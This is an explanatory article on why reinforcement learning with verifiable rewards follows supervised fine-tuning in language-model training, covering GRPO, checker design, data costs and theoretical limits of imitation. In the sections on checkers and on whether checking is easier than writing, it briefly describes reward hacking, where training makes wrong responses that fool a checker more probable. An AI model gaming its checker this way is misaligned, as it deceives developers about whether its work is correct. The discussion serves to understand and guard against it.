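# Why reinforcement learning follows supervised fine-tuning when answers are cheaper to check than to write

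## How supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning train a language model

Developers mainly use supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to turn a pretrained language model into one that answers questions, solves problems and follows instructions. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example responses written by a person or another model. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own responses, receives a score for each, and shifts towards the kind that score well. Most developers run SFT first and reinforcement learning afterwards. The reason for adding the second stage is not obvious, since a developer who has good examples could collect more of them instead. The question matters most in fields such as mathematics and parts of biomedicine, where a computer can easily check a final result but an expert needs time to write out a full solution.

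### Pretraining: predicting the next word

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the beginning of a text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In pretraining, the developer passes a very large body of text through the model and adjusts its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, so that the token that really came next becomes more probable. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) writes the aim as maximising the sum of $\log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ over all positions $t$, where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ is everything before it and $\theta$ stands for the parameters. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood, which means searching for the parameter values that make the given data most probable.

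A pretrained model continues text, which is different from answering a question. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on reinforcement learning, Verma (2026) gives the example of a model that responds to "What is the capital of France?" with more quiz questions about Germany and Italy, because one quiz question usually follows another in its training data.

### Supervised fine-tuning

SFT keeps the aim of pretraining and changes the text. The training data now consist of pairs: a prompt $x$ and a gold answer $y$, meaning a complete ideal response, with its reasoning, for the model to imitate. Xu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Toward large reasoning models*, a survey, point out one further difference from pretraining, which is that the calculation generally counts only the tokens of the answer and ignores those of the question. For a single pair the quantity that training tries to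 make small, the loss, is

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Each token of the gold answer adds its own term to the loss. The term is about 0.1 if the model gave the token a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if it gave a probability of 0.01. The loss falls only when the model gives more probability to the exact tokens in the gold answer, so SFT gives no credit for a different solution that is equally correct. The model predicts each token from the gold answer's earlier tokens, not from tokens it generated itself. Every token has the same weight in the sum, whether it is a connecting word or the number on which the solution depends.

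Supervised fine-tuning is stable and gives the model something to learn from at every token. In one of Verma's runs, the loss fell from 1.286 to 0.307 in 313 steps, and the share of tokens the model predicted correctly rose from 75.4% to 93.3%. If those losses are averages per token, as is usual, the typical probability the model gave to the next token of the example rose from about 0.28 to about 0.74.

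### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses prompts and a checker (often called a "verifier" in the literature), which is a program, rule or model that decides whether a response is correct. The model writes several responses to each prompt, sampling each token from its own probabilities, so the responses differ. The checker gives each response a reward $r$, usually 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. An update then makes the tokens of successful responses more probable and those of failed responses less probable, and the updated model writes the next batch.

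The objective, in the form that *DéjàQ* (2026) gives it, is to maximise

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model, called the policy in reinforcement learning. The first term is the average reward over the responses the model would write. With rewards of 0 and 1, this average is the probability that a response passes the checker. The second term penalizes the model for moving its probabilities away from those of a reference model, normally the same model before this stage began, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) found that a smaller $\beta$ let the model move further from the reference model, and that larger moves typically went with lower average scores across all their tests.

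### GRPO and a worked example

A reward of 1 is hard to interpret on its own, since on an easy question almost every response earns it. Reinforcement learning algorithms therefore compare each reward with a baseline, the reward to expect on that prompt, and call the difference the advantage. The older algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimization) trains a second network to predict the baseline, typically one about as large as the model. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, removed the second network. Their algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples a group of $G$ responses to the same question and uses the group's own average as the baseline:

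$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Every token in response $i$ receives the same advantage $A_i$, because the reward is for the whole response. A positive advantage raises the probabilities of those tokens, and a negative one lowers them. The algorithm also limits the size of each step. Once a token's probability has moved beyond a narrow band around its old value (about 20% in Verma's account), moving it further in that direction does not increase the training objective.

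Suppose the model writes 8 responses to one question and 2 of them are correct. The rewards are two ones and six zeros, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct response gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73. Each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. The two upward pushes and six downward pushes add up to zero. The values change with the number of correct responses, as follows.

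| Correct out of 8 | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.433 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

The rarer outcome gets the larger value: a lone success on a hard question moves the model a good deal, and so does a rare failure on an easy one. In the first and last rows nothing happens. If all 8 responses are wrong, every reward equals the mean, every difference is zero, and the group contributes nothing to the update apart from the brake. The same holds if all 8 are right. (The formula would strictly divide zero by zero in these cases, so programmers add a safeguard that returns zero.)

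Groups in which the responses are all right or all wrong are common. A model that solves a question 1% of the time will get all 8 responses wrong in about 92% of groups, while one that solves it half the time will produce a unanimous group less than 1% of the time. Verma's first run had a reward of zero for 156 steps, on a task the model could not yet do. Developers therefore choose questions with the model's ability in mind. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm called DAPO that drops unanimous groups, and concludes that a question's difficulty depends on the model. According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), the developers of the Olmo 3 models discarded prompts that the model already solved too often to learn from.

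Researchers use the same arithmetic to compare models before and after training. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled responses to a question is correct, averaged over the questions in a test. If the model solves a question with probability $p$ on each attempt, pass@k for that question is $1 - (1-p)^k$. At $p$ = 0.25, pass@1 is 25% and pass@8 is about 90%. At $p$ = 0.01, pass@8 is under 8%, but pass@100 is about 63%. Pass@1 therefore measures how reliable the model is on one attempt, while pass@k with a large k comes closer to measuring how many questions it can solve at all. A model can improve on one without improving on the other, so the choice of k matters when reading results. Lambert and colleagues, for instance, report their coding tests at pass@10 and their mathematics tests on a single response.

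### Gold answers, answer keys and checkers

Discussions of training data often use "the answer" or "the label" for three different things. A school problem shows the difference. A baker packs 96 rolls into bags of 8 and sells all but two of the bags at 3 euros each. How much money does the baker take in?

| | What it looks like for this problem | Which stage needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Gold answer | "96 ÷ 8 = 12, so there are 12 bags. Two stay unsold, which leaves 10. 10 × 3 = 30. The baker takes 30 euros." | SFT |
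| Answer key | 30 | RLVR, as an input to the checker |
| Checker | A program that finds the last number in a response and compares it with 30 | RLVR |

SFT requires the gold answer but no checker, because it doesn't evaluate the model's own responses. RLVR in mathematics requires the answer key and the checker, but not the worked solution, because the model produces the working itself. A response that starts from 36 euros for all 12 bags and subtracts 6 for the unsold ones passes just as well as one that follows the gold answer.

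A gold answer contains the key in its last line, so a collection of gold answers can serve both stages. Shao and colleagues took the roughly 144,000 questions for their reinforcement learning from their SFT data. Keys alone are not enough for SFT, because a bare "30" gives the model no reasoning to imitate and would only train it to state a number straight away.

Some tasks can be checked without an answer key. Program code, for example, can be checked by running a set of tests. About half of the 29,946 prompts that Lambert and colleagues used for RLVR were instructions with a constraint, and a small function for each type of constraint checked whether the response met it. The other half came from two standard collections, GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). For these, a program extracted the final result and compared it with the answer key.

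The checker can be wrong even when the answer key is right. Suppose a response to the baker's problem ends "so the baker takes 30 euros and keeps 2 bags". The last number is 2, so the program in the table marks this correct response as wrong. Another response might multiply 8 by 3 to get 24, add 6 for "the other two bags" and arrive at 30. The same program would accept it, although the reasoning is nonsense. When Lambert and colleagues scored models on MATH and allowed three ways of locating the final result instead of one, reported scores sometimes rose by up to 10 points, with no change in the models. Li and colleagues conclude that "correct" always means correct according to a particular version of a particular checker.

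### The usual order and its history

This order of stages predates RLVR. Lambert and colleagues trace the standard recipe to InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI presented in 2022. It was trained first with SFT on instructions paired with good responses, then on human preferences. In the second step, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank several responses, a separate reward model learns to predict the rankings, and PPO trains the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. This step used no checker because helpfulness and tone have no answer key. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a variant that takes less compute, learns from the ranked pairs without a separate reward model.

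Current practice combines methods from two 2024 papers. In February, Shao and colleagues introduced GRPO and applied it to a mathematics model after SFT, using 64 responses per question. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH. Their rewards came from a learned reward model rather than an automatic checker. In November, Lambert and colleagues named RLVR, which keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a checking function. They acknowledged that earlier work had already trained models using answer matching. They applied SFT, then DPO, then RLVR with PPO. The gains over the DPO model were modest. At 8 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K and from 42.0% to 43.7% on MATH, while at 70 billion parameters, GSM8K accuracy stayed at 93.5%. The combination of GRPO and automatic checks became widely known through DeepSeek-R1,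 whose developers alternated SFT and reinforcement learning twice.

The worked example above suggests why SFT comes first. If a model almost never produces a correct response, nearly every group contains only incorrect responses, and the model can't learn from the rewards. Verma describes a model that was meant to use a search engine but at first wrote only malformed queries, so every response failed in the same way. After SFT on a few hundred well-formed examples, some responses passed and others failed, and the model began to improve with the same reward as before. Starting with SFT can also save computation, since reinforcement learning has to generate whole responses before it can learn from them. The evidence for a strict rule is weaker. Lambert and colleagues started RLVR from both their DPO model and a weaker SFT model, and both reached the same reward on the training questions, though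 the stronger start usually gave better results on test questions.

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes the training of two openly released models. The smaller one, Lightning, went through pretraining, one stage of SFT, and then RLVR. Super went through pretraining, two stages of SFT, and then a joint stage of RLVR and RLHF, with 16 responses to each prompt, each scored by whichever checker or reward model fit its task. NVIDIA's researchers then trained several copies of Super further as specialists, for example in reasoning or in the use of software tools. Finally, they combined the specialists' skills in one model by distillation, which means training a model on responses written by, or scores taken from, a stronger one. In this case the student model wrote the responses and the specialists scored them token by token. The gold answers for the reasoning part of SFT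 also came from other models, chiefly Kimi K3, so a gold answer need not have a human author. The reinforcement learning method is largely that of *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which uses a version of GRPO.

Most published recipes still have SFT followed by RLVR at their core, but there are exceptions. *Olmo 3* (2025) uses SFT, preference tuning and reinforcement learning, in that order, for its main models, but it also includes a separate experiment that applies reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained model. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) uses one formula for both given texts and the model's own responses, so developers can mix the two and vary their timing without a separate algorithm for each stage.

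Researchers disagree about what the RLVR stage contributes. One explanation is that an answer key and a checker are so much cheaper than gold answers that the same budget buys far more training. Another is that SFT has the wrong objective, since a model can come close to the wording of a good response and still get the result wrong, while RLVR trains for the result. A more theoretical explanation is that, when recognising a good response is simpler than producing one, a simple checker narrows the search for a good model to the few candidates that would pass it. Sceptics reply that rewards mainly make the model more reliable at what it could already do after pretraining.

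## The view that checking is cheaper than writing

The simplest explanation for the second stage is that checking answers costs less than writing them. A developer pays an expert to write each gold answer, but pays only once for an answer key or a test program, which a computer can then apply to every response the model writes.

The premise is older than RLVR. Lambert and Ustalov (2023), in the conference tutorial *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace it to a 2018 research proposal based on the assumption that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. Lambert's textbook, also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives it as one of the main reasons why training on human preferences works. Judging can still be expensive, however, and Lambert puts a small contract for human preference data at about \$500,000.

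### Llama 2: comparisons in place of gold answers

In *Llama 2*, a report on a family of openly released models, Touvron, Martin and colleagues at Meta (2023) recall that many of them preferred supervised annotation at the start of the project because of its "denser signal". Reinforcement learning had a reputation for instability, but during the project they found it highly effective, "particularly given its cost and time effectiveness".

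The amounts of data they collected fit this account. They stopped buying gold answers at 27,540 and gathered 1,418,091 human comparisons, about 51 for every gold answer. For each comparison, an annotator wrote a prompt, read two responses from the model and chose the better one. They made this shift partly because they had closely examined 180 examples and found that the model's responses after SFT were often as good as the ones people had written. Paying people to write more answers of similar quality would have improved the model little.

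Touvron and colleagues give no prices for either kind of data, so readers have only their word for the remark about cost. Their rewards also came from a reward model trained on the comparisons, and it became less accurate as the chat model's style moved away from the responses in that training data. Meta therefore kept collecting new comparisons in weekly batches. An answer key doesn't lose accuracy in this way, because 30 euros remains the right answer to the baker's problem however the model's style changes. The cost argument is therefore stronger for RLVR than for Meta's training with a reward model.

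For simple tasks, a human judgement may cost nearly as much as a human answer. In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) cite earlier estimates of \$0.50 to \$1.00 for a gold answer and \$0.67 for a comparison. They also tested how to divide a fixed budget between SFT and preference tuning, mainly with DPO, in more than 1,000 training runs on models of under 10 billion parameters. The runs used 100 to 20,000 examples. Below 1,000 examples, SFT alone did best. With larger budgets, a mix did better, often with most of the money spent on comparisons. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples with a quarter used for SFT matched 20,000 examples with three quarters used for SFT.

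The main experiments assigned the same cost to a gold answer and a comparison, so a lower price can't explain why the mix did better. The model must have learned something from the comparisons that it did not learn from additional gold answers, or learned it faster. When Raghavendra and colleagues varied the relative prices, spending on SFT was better only when the budget was small or a gold answer cost much less than a comparison. Their result only partly applies to RLVR, because DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs rather than on fresh responses. In mathematics, even the best mix was only modestly better than SFT alone.

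### Verifier's law

In 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei made a broader claim, about any task with a quick check. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, begins with tasks such as sudoku, which take a long time to solve and a moment to check. His "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He lists five conditions:

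1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
4. The verdict tracks the real quality of the solution closely.
5. The check can rank solutions by quality, and not only pass or fail them.

Conditions 2 and 3 directly concern the speed of checking and the resources it takes. The usual RLVR reward of 0 or 1 fails condition 5 on any single response, although Wei points out that averaging many such results gives a graded score. Andrej Karpathy, whom Willison (2025) quotes, similarly says that it must be possible to restart the task, make many attempts efficiently, and reward each attempt automatically.

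Wei's main evidence is that most proposed AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. This evidence is weaker than it looks because there are few hard-to-verify benchmarks for comparison. As Wei notes, such a benchmark would struggle to become popular. His explanation of the mechanism is more persuasive. A fast, accurate check lets a developer make many informative updates, and a slow check limits progress however much money is available.

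The essay's most useful point for this view is that a developer can prepare a task to make it easier to check. Reading someone else's program for errors is tedious, but a good set of test cases can check any number of programs. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes as much work as adding them, but once somebody has done the sum and recorded the result, every later check is a simple comparison. In this case the work is saved by reusing the recorded result, since the sum is no easier to verify without it.

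Preparation doesn't make every task easier to check. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Wei's most extreme example is a diet of only bison and broccoli. Anyone can propose it, but testing whether it benefits the general population would take years. No answer key exists until the study is over, and a different diet would need a new study.

### Whether checking is easier in general

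Some AI alignment researchers deny that checking is easier than writing as a general rule. They give an example from the theory of computation. Anyone who has learned some programming can write a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops, but no method can check, for every possible program, whether it halts.

Others reply that this compares the wrong things. A client who orders a program that halts doesn't have to accept every program that does. If the program's behaviour is unclear, the client can ask for a simpler one, or ask for a proof and check that instead. The reply also has a formal version. If some method finds a proof whenever one exists, a checker could ignore the submitted proof and run the method itself. Checking therefore never has to be harder than finding, provided we can choose what counts as a proof.

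The critics answer that sending back unclear work protects the client only while nobody is trying to mislead them. An opponent needs just one bad input that passes, so a checker has to be right about every input. It is usually easy to confirm a security flaw that someone has pointed out, but much harder to confirm that a program has none. Bad inputs that pass would also tend to go unnoticed, so the small number of reports is weak evidence that they are rare.

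Both sides are partly right about training. The developer chooses the tasks and can leave out those that are hard to check. Rejecting a correct but unclear response usually requires no more than generating another. RLVR therefore needs only enough suitable tasks, even if checking isn't easier than writing in general. But reinforcement learning also creates the pressure that worries the critics, because each update makes responses that passed the checker more probable, including wrong ones.

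This pressure makes a checker harder to build. For the research organisation Epoch AI, Barber and Denain gathered the views of 18 people at AI laboratories and at companies that build training tasks. The interviewees consistently named resistance to such exploitation, known as reward hacking, as a key measure of quality. One founder said that achieving it takes "many many iterations".

### Three kinds of check in mathematics

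The work needed to check an answer varies widely, even within mathematics. When a problem has a short final result, nearly all of that work is obtaining the answer key. If an expert has to solve a new problem to get the key, the developer saves only the time needed to write out the steps of a gold answer. Checking saves much more work when the key already exists, as it does for problems from textbooks and past competitions, or when the author builds the question from the answer, for example by multiplying two large primes and asking for the factors.

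Barber and Denain also found that mathematics tasks are relatively easy to produce, because most don't need simulated software for the model to work in. But demand for them may be falling. One interviewee thought that mathematics "might be shrinking" as a share of training tasks, and another said that skills learned from it transfer less well to other work.

Checking a formal proof requires no answer key. Lean is a programming language for stating theorems and writing their proofs as code. A program then tests whether every step follows logically from the previous ones. Any valid proof passes, including one that nobody expected. The developer has to supply only the statement of each theorem, but the model must write its proof in Lean rather than ordinary language.

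Proofs in prose take a lot of work to check because they have neither a single number to compare nor formal steps to test. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* describes running an internal model on ten research-level problems and notes that, unlike short-answer mathematics, such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. A reviewer would have to read each of a thousand attempts at one problem, whereas an answer key could be used to check a thousand attempts at a short-answer problem with almost no extra work.

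### Problems that nobody has solved

The cost argument is strongest for open problems. Nobody can be paid to write a gold answer to a problem that nobody knows how to solve, but a proof checker can verify a proposed proof of it just as well as a proof from a textbook exercise.

OpenAI published several results of this kind in October 2026. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, dated 6 October, accompanied a broad set of new results from an internal model, with Lean versions of proofs. Three more results followed on 26 October. According to 张 (2026), in the Chinese news report *OpenAI公布数学、计算机和物理学3项新发现*, the model disproved the exponential time hypothesis on 16 October and proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how waves focus, on 18 October, with a Lean version of each finished the next day. The exponential time hypothesis sets a limit on how fast any algorithm can solve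 a basic type of logic problem. Researchers generally believed it, and hundreds of papers relied on it, so an expert asked for a gold answer would probably have tried to prove it.

A committee of physicists and mathematicians still had to review the third result of 26 October, which includes a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, exists as a well-defined theory in four dimensions. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explain in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard question is whether the theorem proved is the one announced. OpenAI's first formal statement was slightly too weak to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them. In early November, Douglas and colleagues were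 still comparing the Lean definitions with the standard ones in physics and mathematics.

Translating a proof into Lean can also take human effort. OpenAI says in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that its staff helped translate the proofs of an earlier set of results, while the model produced the arguments. These examples concern the effort of checking a model's output and are not evidence about how OpenAI trained the model.

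### The two budgets

The cost explanation can be written as two formulas. Let $N$ be the number of training questions and $g$ the price of one gold answer. Then

$$C_{\text{SFT}} = N g$$

For RLVR, let $V$ be the cost of building the checker, $k$ the price of one answer key, $m$ the number of responses the model writes to each question over the whole of training, $s$ the cost of generating one response and $c$ the cost of checking it. Then

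$$C_{\text{RLVR}} = V + N k + N m\,(s + c)$$

Both formulas leave out the questions themselves and the computation for updating the model. RLVR becomes the cheaper option once $N$ is larger than

$$N^{*} = \frac{V}{g - k - m(s + c)}$$

provided that the bottom of the fraction is positive. If it is zero or negative, RLVR costs more at any scale.

The following figures for short-answer mathematics are invented but plausible. A specialist paid \$60 an hour takes an hour to write a gold answer. An answer key costs \$4 because most keys come from existing collections, and the checker costs \$20,000 to build and test. The model writes 100 responses to each question. Each response has 4,000 tokens and costs \$0.06 at \$15 per million tokens, and checking it costs almost nothing. RLVR therefore costs \$4 + \$6 = \$10 per question on top of the checker. This is \$50 less than a gold answer, so RLVR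 breaks even at 20,000 / 50 = 400 questions. For 10,000 questions, SFT would cost \$600,000 and RLVR \$120,000. With \$600,000, RLVR could cover 58,000 questions.

Under these assumptions, and excluding the cost of the checker, the model could write more than 900 responses per question before RLVR cost as much as the gold answer. The formulas don't measure how much the model learns from a question under each method, so equal spending may not bring equal improvement.

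### What answers and tasks cost

Published figures suggest that the advantage is much smaller for long professional tasks. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test of AI models on work from 44 occupations, reports how long experts took to do a task and to review a model's attempt. On 220 tasks, doing the work took an average of 404 minutes, worth \$361 at median wages, and reviewing the model's attempt took 109 minutes, worth \$86. Patwardhan and colleagues think the true market cost is probably higher, because their experts were unusually experienced. Hourly pay also varies widely. Mercor, a company that supplies people for this work, gives an average of \$31 in early 2026 and a range from \$12 to over \$200 on its page *AI Trainer Salary*.

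Reviewing a piece of work therefore cost about a quarter as much as producing it. That difference is too small for reinforcement learning, where the model needs several attempts at each task. Eight expert reviews would cost \$688, nearly twice the price of one gold answer. The cost argument works only if a machine does the repeated checking. Patwardhan and colleagues trained a model to compare pieces of work as their experts would. It agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, and the researchers don't regard it as a full substitute for expert review.

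Building an automatic check for a complex task is expensive too. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees put the price of a training task, including its checker, at \$200 to \$2,000, with \$20,000 possible but rare. A task in which the model operates software may also need a copy of that software. SemiAnalysis, an industry newsletter, reports that a replica of a website costs about \$20,000 as a one-time purchase, which would add \$100 per task if spread over 200 tasks. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned around \$300,000 for a high-quality replica of a product as complex as Slack.

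There can also be a hidden cost. If the model fails a new task every time, the task may be impossible. One founder said that the way to rule this out is to have another person solve it without help. The developer has then paid for something close to a gold answer anyway.

Sampling the responses also costs money. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) estimated this cost for the long tasks they expected to be typical within a year. With 64 responses of 500,000 tokens each, at \$15 per million tokens, one training run costs \$480 per task, and using the task in five runs costs \$2,400. Their company sells training tasks, and they use the figure to argue that laboratories should spend more on each one, so they have an interest in a high estimate. The \$15 is also the price customers paid for an existing model, and a developer's own costs are probably lower.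 At the 100,000 tokens per response they gave as typical in August 2025, a run would cost \$96 per task.

The table compares the cost per question in three cases, excluding the cost of building a shared checker or replica. The middle column combines prices from different sources and kinds of task, so it shows only the rough scale.

| | Short-answer mathematics (illustrative) | Long computer task, automatic check | Professional task, expert review |
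|---|---|---|---|
| One gold answer | \$60 | \$361 | \$361 |
| Key, or task with checker | \$4 | \$200–2,000 | none |
| Responses per question | 100 | 320 | 8 |
| Cost per response | \$0.06 | \$7.50 | \$86 (review only) |
| Total for reinforcement learning | \$10 | \$2,600–4,400 | \$688 |

For the long computer task, reinforcement learning costs at least seven times as much as a gold answer. Even if computation cost a third of the list price and the task sold at the lowest price, the total would be \$1,000. Laboratories still buy such tasks, in contracts that are often worth six or seven figures per quarter. Unless gold answers for these tasks would cost several times more than the GDPval average, the buyers must expect some benefit from reinforcement learning other than saving money.

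The price of a gold answer also varies, and can fall to a fraction of a cent when a stronger model writes it. Raghavendra and colleagues paid \$0.0023 for each gold answer that GPT-4o wrote for school mathematics. Preference data is also cheaper when models produce it. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) puts a human-labelled pair at \$1.30 and a pair generated and labelled by models at one to two cents. When gold answers are this cheap, SFT costs less than RLVR even for short problems. The cost argument therefore applies mainly to questions that no available model can answer well enough to serve as a teacher.

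### Many responses, one bit each

The "denser signal" that first attracted Meta's researchers to gold answers also affects how many samples training needs. A pass or fail verdict carries at most one bit of information, and reaches that maximum only when half the responses pass. If 1% pass, the average is about 0.08 bits per response, so 100 responses yield about 8 bits. A gold answer contains far more. Verma's SFT run began with a loss of 1.286 per token, so each token carried about 1.9 bits that the model had not predicted, or more than 500 bits for an answer of 300 tokens. Many of those bits concern wording rather than correctness, so the comparison overstates the advantage of SFT, but it shows why reinforcement learning needs so many samples.

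The developer pays $(s+c)/p$ on average for each correct response, where $p$ is the pass rate. At a pass rate of 1%, that is \$6 in the mathematics example, a tenth of the price of the gold answer, and \$750 for the long computer task, about twice the price of a gold answer. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks with a pass rate of at least 2 to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. Barber and Denain also heard that SFT is more practical when good examples are fairly easy to produce and a reliable checker is hard to build.

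A developer who has a checker can also use it for SFT, by sampling many responses, discarding the failures and training on the rest as gold answers. Touvron and colleagues did something similar in the earlier rounds of their training. They sampled several responses to each prompt, fine-tuned on the one that the reward model scored highest, and added PPO only later. Laboratories also use the tasks they buy to produce examples for SFT, and one founder told Barber and Denain that laboratories behind the leaders tend to prefer SFT because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to set up. The low cost of checking can explain why a developer wants a checker, but not why the developer should use its verdicts as rewards rather than to select examples for more SFT.

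## The view that imitation aims at the wrong target

A second explanation for reinforcement learning is that gold answers would be the wrong thing to train on even if they took no effort to write. Maximum likelihood makes a model resemble its demonstrators (the people or models that wrote the gold answers), but the developer wants correct responses. On this view, SFT has a limit that more data cannot remove. Goldberg (2023), a researcher in language processing, presented much of this case in an online note a few months after ChatGPT appeared. The case rests on five arguments, some much stronger than others.

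### Copying the demonstrators' mistakes

The SFT loss is lowest when the model gives every response the same probability as the demonstrators do. Suppose that demonstrators answer a question correctly 60% of the time and otherwise all give the same wrong answer. If the model is correct with probability $q$, its average loss is

$$-0.6 \ln q - 0.4 \ln (1-q)$$

This is smallest at $q$ = 0.6, where it is about 0.67. A model that is correct 90% of the time has a loss of 0.98, so by this measure the better model is worse. Further gold answers from the same demonstrators only bring $q$ closer to 0.6. The average reward, by contrast, is simply $q$. It is highest at 100%, provided the checker is right. (The penalty for moving away from the reference model keeps the optimum slightly lower.)

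*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2024) proves a general version. A perfect imitator of several demonstrators never scores higher than the best of them if it samples its responses from its own probabilities. But a model can instead always give its most probable answer, which in the example is right every time because 60% is more than 40%. Developers can approach this by lowering the temperature setting, which concentrates sampling on the most probable tokens. The effect resembles a majority vote among the demonstrators.

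Zhang and colleagues tested this on chess. They trained small models to predict the moves in human games from the website Lichess. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, and another on games by players rated up to 1300. Both reached a rating of about 1500 when they almost always played their most probable move. Most of the gain came from a small number of positions where the choice of move mattered a lot. A third model, trained on games by players rated up to 1500, did not surpass those players. Its training games were less varied, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that a majority vote therefore had fewer individual errors to cancel out.

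The reply therefore depends on whether the demonstrators make the same mistakes. Suppose they are right 90% of the time on the easier half of the questions and 30% of the time on the harder half, which is again 60% overall. If their wrong answers to each hard question are scattered, with none as common as the correct answer, the most probable answer is still always correct. If a shared misconception leads the other 70% to the same wrong answer, the most probable answer is wrong on every hard question and the score drops to 50%, below the 60% from sampling. Zhang and colleagues caution that cancelling out errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions that a human expert could not.

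A developer with a checker can discard the wrong gold answers before training. In the 60% example, the remaining answers are all correct, so a model that imitated them perfectly would also be correct. The argument therefore counts against imitating unchecked answers, but does not by itself support using rewards.

### Correct answers in other words

The SFT loss also rises when the model prefers different wording from the gold answer's, even if its own is just as good. Goldberg calls this perhaps the most intuitive argument against SFT but is unconvinced, since SFT works very well in practice. There is also a theoretical reason to doubt it, because a model that perfectly copies an infallible demonstrator, wording included, is infallible too. Penalizing differences in wording can do harm only when the copy is imperfect, because the model may then get closer to the demonstrator's phrasing without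 getting closer to the right result.

Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) prove in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* that maximum likelihood can fail with any number of gold answers, even if all of them are correct. In an invented example, a question has 20 possible responses, and two candidate rules define which are correct. The true rule accepts 11 responses and the false rule accepts 10. Only one response satisfies both, and the demonstrator always writes that one. The model can only pick a rule and spread its probability evenly over the responses that rule accepts. The false rule gives the observed response a probability of 1/10 and the true rule gives it 1/11, so maximum likelihood picks the false rule. The model is then right one time in ten, and more gold answers would only strengthen its preference for the false rule.

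The problem here is the likelihood objective, not learning from demonstrations. A learner could avoid it by giving the response that both rules accept. Joshi and colleagues describe a similar algorithm, which takes a weighted vote among all the rules that still fit the data. It uses no reward and makes fewer than 20 mistakes with a million candidate rules.

They also show that maximum likelihood does well when the demonstrator's habits belong to a small set of possibilities that the model can represent. In the invented case, a model able to put all its probability on one response would have copied the demonstrator and been right. More flexibility brings a different risk, because many models can fit the training questions equally well but disagree about new ones. It is unclear how much either failure affects real language models, which are very flexible but also tend to generalise sensibly.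 The wording argument can matter, as the theorem shows, but Goldberg's observation about practice suggests that it usually doesn't matter much.

### No negative feedback

Goldberg finds it more persuasive that gold answers show the model only correct responses. A careless or hostile teacher who only demonstrates can mislead a learner by leaving out important cases. A learner who can propose an answer and be told whether it is correct doesn't depend on the teacher's choice of examples.

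*PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a learner gains more from checking one answer than from seeing any number of demonstrations. Every question has three possible answers, A, B and C, of which two are correct. Either A is correct for every question and the other correct answer varies between B and C with no regular pattern, or B and C are correct for every question and A never is. A learner with a checker can try A once. If A passes, the learner can answer A from then on, and if it fails, B is always correct. If the learner has only demonstrations and the demonstrator never shows A, the learner sees a mixture of Bs and Cs that fits both possibilities. Answering A might then be wrong every time, while answering B or C might be wrong on half of all new questions.

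This is compatible with the algorithm of Joshi and colleagues, whose guaranteed limit on mistakes depends on how many rules are possible. With $n$ questions and no regular pattern, there are $2^n + 1$ possible rules, so the limit is about $n$ mistakes, or one per question.

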